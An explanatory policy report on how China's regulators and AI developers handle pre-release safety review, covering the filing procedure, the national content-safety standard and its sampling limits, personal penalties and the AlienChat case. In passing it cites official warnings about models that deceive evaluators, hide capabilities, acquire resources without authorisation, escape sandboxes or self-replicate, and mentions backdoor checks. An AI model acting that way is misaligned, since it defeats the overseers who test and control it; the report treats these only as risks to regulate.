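# Why AI developers in state-directed systems adopt or skip safety review before release

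## What is a state-directed regime, and who decides whether an AI model is safe to release?

In a state-directed regime for artificial intelligence, the government both steers the industry's development and controls its access to the public. China is the main example, and its laws provide for both. Article 3 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and calls for planning development and security together. Under the 2023 rules for chatbots and image generators, published in English by AGORA as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the state encourages home-grown algorithms and chips and requires any provider whose service could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment.

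The United States government also tests advanced models, but mostly by agreement with developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 study of both countries' agencies, describes a federal testing centre with no power over releases and a June 2026 executive order that encourages developers to hand over their models up to 30 days before release. A company that declines can still launch. However, the government has also used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models.

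Pre-release safety review means any testing or approval of a model or service for harmful behaviour before the public can use it. The developer or the state may do it, and Chinese legal terms make the two easy to confuse. A "security assessment" is mainly the provider's own work, although the term suggests an official inspection. Under the rules in AppInChina's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018), which regulators wrote with blogs, chat rooms and short videos in mind, the provider tests its service or hires someone to do so, fixes any problems, and submits a report before launch. Officials then read the report and may visit the premises if they think it necessary. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), also separate the provider's assessment (Article 27) from the regulators' (Article 28). DLA Piper's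 *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm guide, describes the assessments as something the authorities conduct, but the rules themselves better fit a process in which the developer produces most of the evidence and the state judges it.

"Release" here means offering a service to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a laboratory could train a very capable model and run it internally for months without triggering the duty to assess it.

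Central direction alone does not produce this arrangement. Vietnam, another one-party state, came fairly close to it with the Law on Artificial Intelligence that its National Assembly passed in December 2025. Providers must classify their systems by risk before putting them on the market, and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. Russia, by contrast, had no general filing duty for chatbots at the end of 2025, and its 2020 law on experimental legal regimes lets the government lift existing rules for firms trying out digital technology. Neither country has much of a record to study yet, but China does. Its main rules have been in force long enough for people to see how companies respond. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the state's filing procedure, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*.

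### The bodies with power over a release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most because it runs the filing procedure, in which a provider submits a generative AI service and gets it listed before public launch. Asia Society calls this the primary clearance mechanism for such services. Applications start locally, and the provincial cyberspace office passes them to the national one, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for companies in that city. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. His dual role in approving chatbots and managing the Party's messaging largely explains what the CAC looks for.

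The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has less say over any single launch. It handles industrial policy and technical standards, and it was one of the seven agencies that issued the Interim Measures. Its research academy, CAICT, tests models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a range of evaluations at CAICT and similar institutes, from output that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but notes that their quality is sometimes unclear. In November 2025 CAICT reported on fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high risk. The Interim Measures give CAICT no veto, so a bad result does not by itself stop a service from launching.

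TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, defines what counts as passing. Its current standard, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), is only recommended, but its introduction ties it directly to filing and testing. Companies that face the test helped write the standard. The drafting organisations include units of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

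That ministry runs the police, who share the CAC's authority to read security assessments and inspect providers. In 2026 they inspected already registered models nationwide. The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, is less involved in the launch decision. It did not co-sign the Interim Measures, and its role rests mainly on a requirement in the 2018 rules that providers set up a way to assist state security organs.

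The Party leadership has authority over all of these. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body, oversees the CAC, and Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, is a member. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the commission's office as a principal drafter of the law. None of the published rules gives the leadership a vote on a particular model, but it sets the priorities that everyone below it has to interpret.

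According to Asia Society's analysis, no single Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the most severe AI risks and has authority across the ministries involved. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as the country's AI safety institute, but it does not fill this gap, because it is a network of existing institutions and, as Singer and colleagues point out, does no testing of its own.

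The Ministry of Commerce recently took on a role in deciding which models can leave the country. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) stresses that companies had to begin registering exports at once, before the controls take effect. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists the traits that would rule out export, including a high success rate at escaping sandboxes (sealed test environments) and at self-replication. Such criteria are odd in a trade rule when the standard for domestic launches has nothing like them.

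### The main rules, in order

China has no single AI law and no single AI regulator. A developer works from several instruments, of which five matter most here:

- March 2022: the recommendation-algorithm provisions require services that can influence public opinion to file their algorithms with the CAC.
- January 2023: the deep synthesis provisions, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), extend filing and security assessment to synthetic media and make app stores check for both.
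- August 2023: the Interim Measures apply the same two duties to generative AI services for the public.
- November 2025: national standard GB/T 45654 takes effect, with 31 named risks and a numerical pass mark.
- January 2026: the amended Cybersecurity Law adds an article on AI and raises fines, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains.

The new article in the Cybersecurity Law commits the government to supporting AI research, data and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it doesn't specify any new test for developers. More legislation may follow, since the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 lists comprehensive AI legislation as a priority, though it gives no date.

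Under the 2022 provisions, a company had ten working days after launch to file its algorithm, but generative AI developers were later expected to finish filing before launch.

### Content safety and frontier risk

Content safety means keeping a model from producing text or images that are illegal or politically forbidden. Frontier risk means the risk of severe harm from highly capable models, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. It also includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it.

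Content safety and frontier risk call for different tests. A tester checks content safety by asking the model a large set of questions and judging whether the answers are acceptable. Testing for frontier risk means trying to find the limits of what the model can do, such as whether it can walk a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen or copy itself to another machine. A model can do very well on content safety tests while its frontier risk remains unknown.

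The national standard is almost entirely about content safety. Of its 31 risks, eight concern "socialist core values" (such as subversion, separatism, harm to the national image and obscenity), nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The list omits weapons and loss of control. A recipe for a nerve agent might fall under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but no one has to test for it specifically. The pass mark requires at least 90 percent of sampled outputs to be free of all 31 risks. This is workable for offensive remarks but poorly suited to weapons, since a model that refuses nine requests for help with a weapon and answers the tenth has still helped.

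The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". The standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. When a Chinese official or company promises attention to AI 安全, they may mean forbidden speech, hacked servers or an AI system beyond human control, and readers can tell which only from the context.

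Chinese authorities know about frontier risk. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, the September 2026 edition also warns of models that acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. But these warnings have not become requirements that developers must meet before launch. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that the existing requirements mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are arguing for new rules on catastrophic risk, but the standard's own list supports their conclusion.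 Newer state testing work may not close the gap either. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported on a state-led effort whose stated concerns include data leaks and hallucinations.

### The developers and their decision

Chinese developers fall into two groups. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent are established technology companies, for which AI models are one business among many. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax are start-ups that depend on their models. This difference probably matters for safety review. An established company has other services that a regulator could penalize, and those that run social media or video platforms have had years of practice with similar paperwork, because the 2018 assessment rules already applied to such platforms. A start-up has less other business to lose and fewer staff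 to spare, and a delay to its one product does it more harm.

Size is not the only factor, though. Companies in both groups publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes this as the approach Chinese AI companies favour. Once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model, a regulator cannot withdraw it the way it could suspend a chatbot.

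Whichever group it belongs to, a developer faces a decision with a simple core. Write *p* for the chance that the authorities catch it skipping a review, *L* for what it would then lose, and *C* for what the review costs in staff, computing and delay. A developer that looks only to its own losses carries out the review when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

As a hypothetical example, if a review costs 2 million yuan and being caught skipping it would cost the developer 40 million, it pays to review once the chance of being caught exceeds 5 percent. The loss, *L*, can include fines, a suspended service, personal penalties for managers and lost political favour.

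On this reasoning, whether a developer tests for a harm depends on whether the authorities check for it. Regulators check for forbidden political content, so *p* is high for that risk and developers test for it. If no official checks whether a model can help with a cyberattack, *p* is close to zero for that risk, and developers have little reason to test for it even if *L* is enormous.

Some evidence fits the pattern that the inequality predicts. After their 2026 inspections, the police reported that most operators had concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. However, the police have their own interest in data security and may be more inclined to find fault there.

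DeepSeek fits this pattern less well. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that the company has tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. The national standard did not require these tests. Either officials privately pressed for them, or some developers want to know what their models can do even when nobody will check.

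## What must a developer do before launching a service in China?

A developer releasing its own chatbot to the public in mainland China normally goes through two procedures. It first registers its algorithms, which is mostly paperwork. It then submits the service for what Chinese lawyers call large-model filing, in which officials use the model themselves and can keep sending it back until they are satisfied. No published regulation fully describes this second procedure. Outsiders know about it mainly from a municipal guide, lawyers who have taken clients through it, and the national standard that companies test against.

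### Which services need to file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires assessment and filing only for generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators read this wording broadly, though it suggests social media. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. It concludes that the rule covers practically every chatbot and image generator open to the public, whether used in a chat window or through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). Some industry insiders said that regulators had also applied it to products meant only for businesses.

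One product can need both the generative AI filing and the older registration. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, gives the example of a product that combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms. According to the guide, the generative model needs the filing and the search and ranking algorithms need the registration. The lawyers in Bit Wise's interviews described generative models going through both, so a company may get different advice depending on whom it asks.

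A business that builds on another company's filed model must register its application with the local cyberspace office, but the Guangzhou guide exempts it from submitting a safety assessment report. This would apply to a travel website that adds an assistant by calling a filed model. If the website instead trained an open-weight model further on its own data, it would probably have to file. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, counts fine-tuned models as newly developed, along with models trained from scratch.

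### Algorithm registration

In Guangzhou, the older procedure under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms has two online stages. The company first registers itself. Once officials approve its details, it enters the algorithm and the products that use it. It attaches a letter of commitment, a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the description it will make public.

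The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found in the system's user manual that companies also have to list their datasets. The government did not appear to gain direct access to the algorithms or the underlying code. Carnegie could not tell from the manual whether the self-assessment was cursory, comprehensive or something in between. The lawyers whom Bit Wise consulted two years later regarded this registration as relatively easy and largely a formality.

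Most registered generative AI tools in China evidently never went through the large-model filing, which is the harder procedure. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* (2025) counted 3,739 tools from about 2,353 companies in the registry by April 2025. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that only 346 services had completed the large-model filing by the end of March. The registry total is roughly eleven times larger, though the figures are not exactly comparable because a company can enter one model more than once. Baidu registered its Ernie model both as a consumer service and as technology for business clients.

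### Large-model filing

The Guangzhou guide sets out the filing in six steps:

1. The company contacts the cyberspace office of its province and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It tests the model in-house, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
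5. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing. If not, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model, following the office's comments, and submits again.
6. The CAC reviews the documents and the model a second time. If it approves, the company receives a filing number. If it refuses, the company has to begin the filing again.

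Before launching a service in China, a developer must submit a package that includes a safety self-assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The developer also describes its training data, how its algorithm works and how it moderates content.

The test accounts let officials check whether the product matches the paperwork. Guangzhou asks for two kinds, one with the company's moderation filters switched on and one with them off. Filters can hide a model's bad answers by intercepting them before the user sees them, so officials use the unfiltered account to see what the model itself produces. The national standard also applies its main pass mark to raw model output. A developer that relies on filters alone therefore risks failing, and has a reason to train the model itself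 to give acceptable answers.

The CAC does not publish its test questions. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content control comes first, and some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations, which they did not name. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether provincial offices test models or only forward the documents, and on whether the company or the CAC starts the process. According to the Guangzhou guide, in Guangdong the company applies and the province runs its own test, but practice may differ elsewhere.

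All this usually takes two to five months, by Qian's estimate, and the company can't run the review alongside development because it must submit a finished model. In February 2026 Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average to two months and now offered companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models, more than any other place in China. A local government that advertises its filing speed presumably wants AI companies to settle there, which gives it some interest in helping them pass the review.

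### What the national standard requires

Most of the self-assessment's content comes from the standard GB/T 45654-2025. In CSET's translation, the standard covers training data, the model's outputs and how the company runs the service. Under the standard, the company builds its own test materials, with minimum sizes that depend on the kind of risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Test questions per risk | Blocked keywords per risk | "Must refuse" questions per risk |
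|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | no minimum | no minimum |
| Violations of individuals' rights | 7 | 20 | no minimum | no minimum |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive uses | 2 | 20 | no minimum | no minimum |

These minimums add up to 1,130 test questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870 or more. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries. The company must update the keywords every week and the test questions every month. The minimums in the table emphasize politics. Subversion requires at least 50 test questions and 200 keywords, compared with 20 questions and no keywords for invasion of privacy.

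The company also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when the model refuses. The model must refuse the questions in the first bank and answer those in the second, which must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that declined to talk about Chinese politics would fail, because it has to give acceptable answers to the questions in the second bank.

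The company, or an outside assessor, then draws samples and compares the results with these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data (text, images, audio, video) | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | at least 98% clean |
| Model outputs, by hand | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
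| Model outputs, by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the company also samples its content and may not use the source if more than 5 percent is illegal or "unhealthy". It repeats the check after collecting the data.

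Most of these figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", but the 90 percent threshold for outputs and the 5 percent limit on data sources are in the main text. The distinction may not matter much to a company whose application depends on officials who use the standard as their guide, though it gives those officials some discretion.

Much of the rest of the assessment is checking records. For training data, the assessor looks for proof that the company trained and examined its labellers, and that different people did the labelling and the reviewing. But the records may not reflect what happens in practice. Global Times reported that in their 2026 inspections, the police found a leading developer whose suppliers handled all the qualifications and training of outsourced labellers without the developer's knowledge. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard,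 because competition is fierce and companies release new models so quickly.

### What a 90 percent pass mark can detect

Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to 8 percent of the questions in a large test bank. An assessor draws 1,000 questions at random, and the model passes if it fails no more than 100.

The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.08 = 80. Chance will move the actual number up or down, and the usual measure of that movement, the standard deviation, is

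√(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 8.6.

The expected number of failures is 80, which is 20 below the limit of 100, or about 2.3 standard deviations. A random sample exceeds its average by that much about once in a hundred tries, so the model passes about 99 percent of the time. The standard requires two such samples, one judged by people and one by software. If the two were independent and equally accurate, the model would pass both about 98 percent of the time.

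By the same arithmetic, the test distinguishes fairly well between models near its limit. A model that fails 10 percent of the questions has roughly an even chance of passing, and one that fails 12 percent has about a 3 percent chance. A model straight out of its first training, with no work on its behaviour, could easily do much worse and would then fail the test. The sampling therefore shows whether a developer has done substantial work on content, which is presumably what its designers wanted.

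The test is much weaker at finding failures that cluster in one area, because it averages results across all 31 risks. Suppose a company's bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, including the minimum 20 on each of the seven risks to individuals' rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. A random draw of half the bank will include about 70 of those 140 questions. A model could fail all of them and still score about 93 percent if it passed the rest of the test.

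The refusal test also covers political subjects, and it allows 15 wrong answers out of 300. It catches a model that is weak on several forbidden subjects but can miss one that fails completely on a single subject. If 20 of the 500 "must refuse" questions concern separatism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and a model that answers all 12 will usually stay within the limit. An official with a test account could quickly find the problem by asking about separatism directly, which may be one reason the CAC does not rely on the company's report.

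The test can easily miss rare failures. If one question in 10,000 sets off a very harmful answer, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including such a question. If it did include one, the answer would count as one of the hundred failures allowed, with the same weight as a rude generalisation about people from another province. Testers also draw each question only once, from a bank that the company wrote. The method does not require them to keep rephrasing a refused request until the model answers, as a determined user would.

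The standard describes risk test questions as ones capable of drawing out risky answers, so a model that fails 8 percent of them, as in the example, may fail far less often when people ask for help with an email. The score can be used to compare a model with the pass mark, but it does not directly estimate harm in everyday use.

### Changes since the 2024 document

Before the national standard, companies worked from a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces it in English. The document's 31 risks, question bank sizes and pass marks are nearly the same as the standard's. It required three samples of outputs, while the standard requires two, because it had separate tests for keyword checks and checks by classification models (software that sorts content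 into categories).

The standard omits the 2024 document's instructions to providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on dangers such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 document set no test or pass mark for any of these, so the omission removed a warning rather than a working safeguard, though developers who read the document would at least have come across the subject.

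The older document also required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one that had completed the filing, and it required an assessment of the supply chain for chips and software. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an introduction to the 2024 text, notes that the supply-chain clause was not in the October 2023 draft. The clause had been removed by 2025.

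Under the 2024 document, at least three people had to sign a company's in-house assessment: its legal representative, the person in overall charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. One person could sign in two capacities. The 2025 standard has no such rule, although the filing forms may still ask for signatures. The 2024 document also allowed a company to report that it did not meet a provision, explain why and describe its plan for meeting it. Under the 2025 standard, each item is marked either compliant or non-compliant.

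Under new requirements, companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and keep safety assessment records for important updates. Services that run on a phone or another device also need a safety module that can review outputs on the device.

### Registration or licence?

Chinese rules call the procedure 备案 (*bèi'àn*), which means putting something on record with the authorities. Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about whether it is more than that. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, says lawyers have observed that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld official acceptance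 until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

Accounts differ on whether developers must only register a service or must get it approved. If they only register, the state learns what exists, but developers decide how carefully to test. If they need approval, the state can delay any public launch until it is satisfied with the tests.

The events of 2023 favour Sheehan. The CAC's draft rules of that April pointed developers to a 2018 security assessment, which would also have involved the police. Some lawyers were still calling the process "security assessment 2.0" that summer, and the Interim Measures took effect only on 15 August. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March and let in invited users, but did not open it to everyone until 31 August. Baidu may have spent some of those five months improving the product. But other companies' chatbots opened to the public around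 the same date, which would be unlikely if product work were the only cause of delay. Only 64 services had registered with the CAC by December 2023 (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*).

Bit Wise's interviews, conducted between April and June 2024, also fit the licensing view. The lawyers described officials testing models before launch and companies retraining them over several rounds. One pointed out that a company can't really fail, since it can adjust its model and try again. But some companies could repeat this process for a long time. The Guangzhou guide gives no deadline for either the provincial or the national review, and a long enough delay harms a company almost as much as a refusal.

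The 2024 counts don't show how many models regulators rejected, because the CAC publishes only its approvals. In May, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of 305 known models, or roughly 137, had registered. By August, 190 models had filed successfully. Nobody outside the government knows how many developers of the other 168 models in 36Kr's count were waiting, had given up or had never applied. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned a public launch. If none of those 60 had filed, the rate among the rest was about 56 percent.

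For a company launching its own public chatbot, the evidence is fairly strong that the filing works as a licence. Zhang's description is accurate, however, for the older algorithm registration, and it suits the lighter procedure for applications built on filed models. It also matches the law as written, since Article 17 mentions filing and assessment but no licence. One of Bit Wise's lawyers explained the mismatch between law and practice: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that top leaders had not been the key players in shaping China's AI regulations.

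The licence has become much easier to get. There were 302 filed services by December 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 in January and February 2026. The pace then picked up sharply. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives totals of 1,112 at the end of August and 1,245 at the end of October. New filings averaged about 67 a month in September and October, compared with about 20 a month in 2024. Applications built on filed models grew even faster, from 435 at the end of 2025 to 955 by the end of October.

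In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, spoke of streamlining the filing and reducing companies' costs. The faster approvals that followed do not prove that the tests have become easier, since developers have also learned what officials want. The totals count services, which ABC Color warns is not the same as counting models or companies.

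Officials test the model before they allow its release, so a company that files will almost certainly be caught if its content control is poor. A well-known company that launched without filing would risk punishment and would also be easy to spot, because the CAC publishes a list of the services that have passed.

### When a filed model changes

The rules are much less clear after launch. Article 17 requires providers to update or cancel their filings under the 2022 algorithm rules, but it does not specify how much a model must change before its developer has to go back to the CAC. The national standard requires a new in-house safety assessment after "important" updates but does not define "important". Under the standard, the company must keep the records but does not have to send them to anyone.

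Developers seldom seem to file again for a new version. Qian found that the registry lists families of models, not individual releases. DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share an entry, and Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi each have one entry for successive versions. Regulators had intended the older deep synthesis registration to track updates, but only a few developers refiled in 2022 and 2023.

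Filing numbers support the same conclusion. In October 2026, the technology site IT之家 listed the numbers that Apple had added to the official records of its iPhones in China (*苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号*). The number for Alibaba's Qwen ends in 20230901, which appears to be a date. If so, Alibaba was still using a filing from September 2023 after three years of new models.

A company may have to register an AI service again when it brings the service to a new kind of device. Apple completed the filing of its own AI service for iPhones in July 2026, and *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reported that the company registered the service again for tablets and laptops in November. Regulators may treat a new product as a new service and a new model inside an old product as maintenance. If so, they are focusing on the less important change, because a new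 model can have new abilities, while a laptop mostly gives people another place to use existing ones.

Officials keep some oversight of a service after it launches. Bit Wise found signs of continuing contact between the CAC and providers, much like the regulator's dealings with social media platforms, and a model that began producing forbidden political content would probably attract attention quickly. But for an update within a model family that has already been filed, the developer largely decides whether the change is important enough to test again, and officials may never see the results.

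## When can a developer's staff be punished personally?

When a manager decides that an update needs no new tests, Chinese law lets the authorities pursue the manager as well as the company. Regulators can fine managers and employees and sometimes ban them from senior posts, and prosecutors can charge them with crimes. People harmed by a service can also sue, but they normally sue the company, and the company pays. How strongly each of these risks encourages testing depends on what a person must have done and known before it applies.

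### Fines and bans

The amended Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 both allow fines on a company's directly responsible persons, meaning the manager in charge and any other employee directly responsible for the violation. Neither law defines the phrase further, but regulators would often know whom to investigate first. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to designate someone responsible for cybersecurity, and the privacy law requires those that handle a lot of personal data to give the authorities the name of a data protection officer.

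The fines below are in yuan and come from the translations by CSET and DigiChina.

| Violation | Fine on the company | Fine on each responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity Law, Article 61:** failing to protect its network | warning, and possibly 10,000–50,000 | none |
| The same, if it refuses to fix the problem or harm results | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| The same, with severe consequences such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
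| The same, with exceptionally severe consequences | 2–10 million | 200,000–1 million |
| **Cybersecurity Law, Article 69:** failing to stop prohibited content | warning, and possibly 50,000–500,000 | none |
| The same, if it refuses to fix the problem or the case is serious | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| The same, with exceptionally severe consequences | 2–10 million | 200,000–1 million |
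| **Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66:** ordinary violation | up to 1 million if it refuses to correct | 10,000–100,000 |
| The same, in a grave case | up to 50 million, or 5% of annual revenue | 100,000–1 million |

The 2025 amendments raised the maximum personal fine under the Cybersecurity Law from 100,000 yuan to 1 million yuan (about $147,000), according to *划清AI安全底线!新网络安全法施行 罚款上限提至千万* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. In the most serious cases under Article 69, regulators must also suspend or close the service or revoke the company's licence.

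Neither article of the Cybersecurity Law fines individuals in its lowest penalty tier. A manager who waits for regulators to find a fault and then fixes it quickly has little to fear if nothing bad happened in the meantime. The new Article 73 confirms that the general rules on leniency apply. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, regulators may waive the penalty for a first violation if the harm was minor and the company corrected it promptly. These rules give managers a good reason to obey orders but less reason to look for problems before launch.

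In a grave privacy case, regulators may also bar a person for a period from serving as a director, supervisor, senior manager or data protection officer. The Cybersecurity Law bars people who attack networks, or who supply tools specifically for attacking them, from working in cybersecurity management or key network operations for five years, or for life after a criminal conviction. The police can also detain them for up to 15 days, even if their conduct was not a crime.

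None of the Cybersecurity Law's penalty articles mentions the filing or the security assessment for generative AI, and the new article on AI carries no penalty. The Interim Measures set no fines. They direct regulators to apply other laws or, where none applies, to issue warnings, criticise the company publicly, order corrections or suspend the service. The Cybersecurity Law does directly penalise skipping one kind of pre-release test. Under Article 63, a company that sells key network equipment without the required certification or testing faces fines and possibly the loss of its licence, but the article sets no fine for individuals.

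Privacy law is stricter about skipped reviews. Under Article 55 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a company must assess the effects in advance if it handles sensitive personal data, uses personal data for automated decisions or handles personal data in any other way that could significantly affect people. It must keep the assessment report for at least three years. Article 66 punishes any failure to perform the law's duties, so a manager could in principle be fined for a missing assessment. Some AI developers will have to do this assessment, for example if they train a model on medical records, but it covers harm to the people in the data, not what the finished model can do.

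### Two criminal offences

Article 363 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to produce, copy, publish, sell or disseminate obscene material for profit. The usual maximum is three years in prison. It rises to ten years in serious cases and to life in especially serious ones.

Prosecutors must prove intent and a profit motive. Under Chinese criminal law, people act intentionally if they know that their conduct will cause a harmful result and either want that result or let it happen. Negligence is a crime only where the law specifically provides for it, and Article 363 doesn't. A developer whose filter fails without the developer's knowledge therefore does not commit this offence. A developer who learns that a paid service keeps generating pornography and leaves it running faces a much greater risk of conviction.

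The lawyer 徐 writes in *AI 不雅影像黑产刑事风险解析与受害人维权指引* that a platform faces criminal liability if it builds a feature for generating pornography or deliberately switches off its safety review, and owes compensation to the people it harmed if its review has serious gaps. Since few defendants admit what they knew, 徐 expects investigators to infer it from evidence such as pre-installed "undressing" models, unusually high prices and slang in customer chat groups.

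Article 286-1, on refusing to perform network security management duties, sounds closer to a law against skipping safety review. It applies to a network service provider that neglects its legal duties and then refuses an order from regulators to correct this. The refusal must also have serious results, such as illegal content spreading widely or a damaging leak of user data. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If a company commits the offence, the court fines it and punishes the people directly responsible.

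Article 286-1 is hard to use against missing tests because it applies only if a manager knowingly defied an order. A company that released a badly tested model but withdrew it when told to would not have committed the offence. The duty must also come from a law or an administrative regulation. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank lower, so failing to file under them is probably not enough on its own.

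### AlienChat

The first criminal convictions of AI service providers in China over pornographic output involved AlienChat, a companion chatbot. The two defendants created it in May 2023 through a Shanghai company, connected it to a language model developed abroad and put it in app stores the next month. Customers paid to chat with virtual characters. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) reports that the app ranked popular characters and gave virtual currency to the users who had created them. Some customers complained that characters steered conversations towards explicit sex, often with violence or domination. After users reported the app, police arrested the developer and the operator in April 2024 and the service stopped. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

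The police drew a random sample of 150 paying users, examined 12,495 of their chats, and classed 3,618 (29 percent) as obscene. 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports that these came from 141 of the 150 users, so it would be hard to blame them on a few people who had tricked the model.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing the developer to four years in prison and the operator to 18 months. The main evidence of intent was the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it), which the defendants had repeatedly altered. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) quotes phrases the court found in the prompt, including "explicit sexual content is allowed". The court also found that the defendants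 had advertised the app's sexual chat, according to *陸網友「與AI聊色」！開發者涉「製猥褻物品牟利罪」被判刑4年* (廖, 2026).

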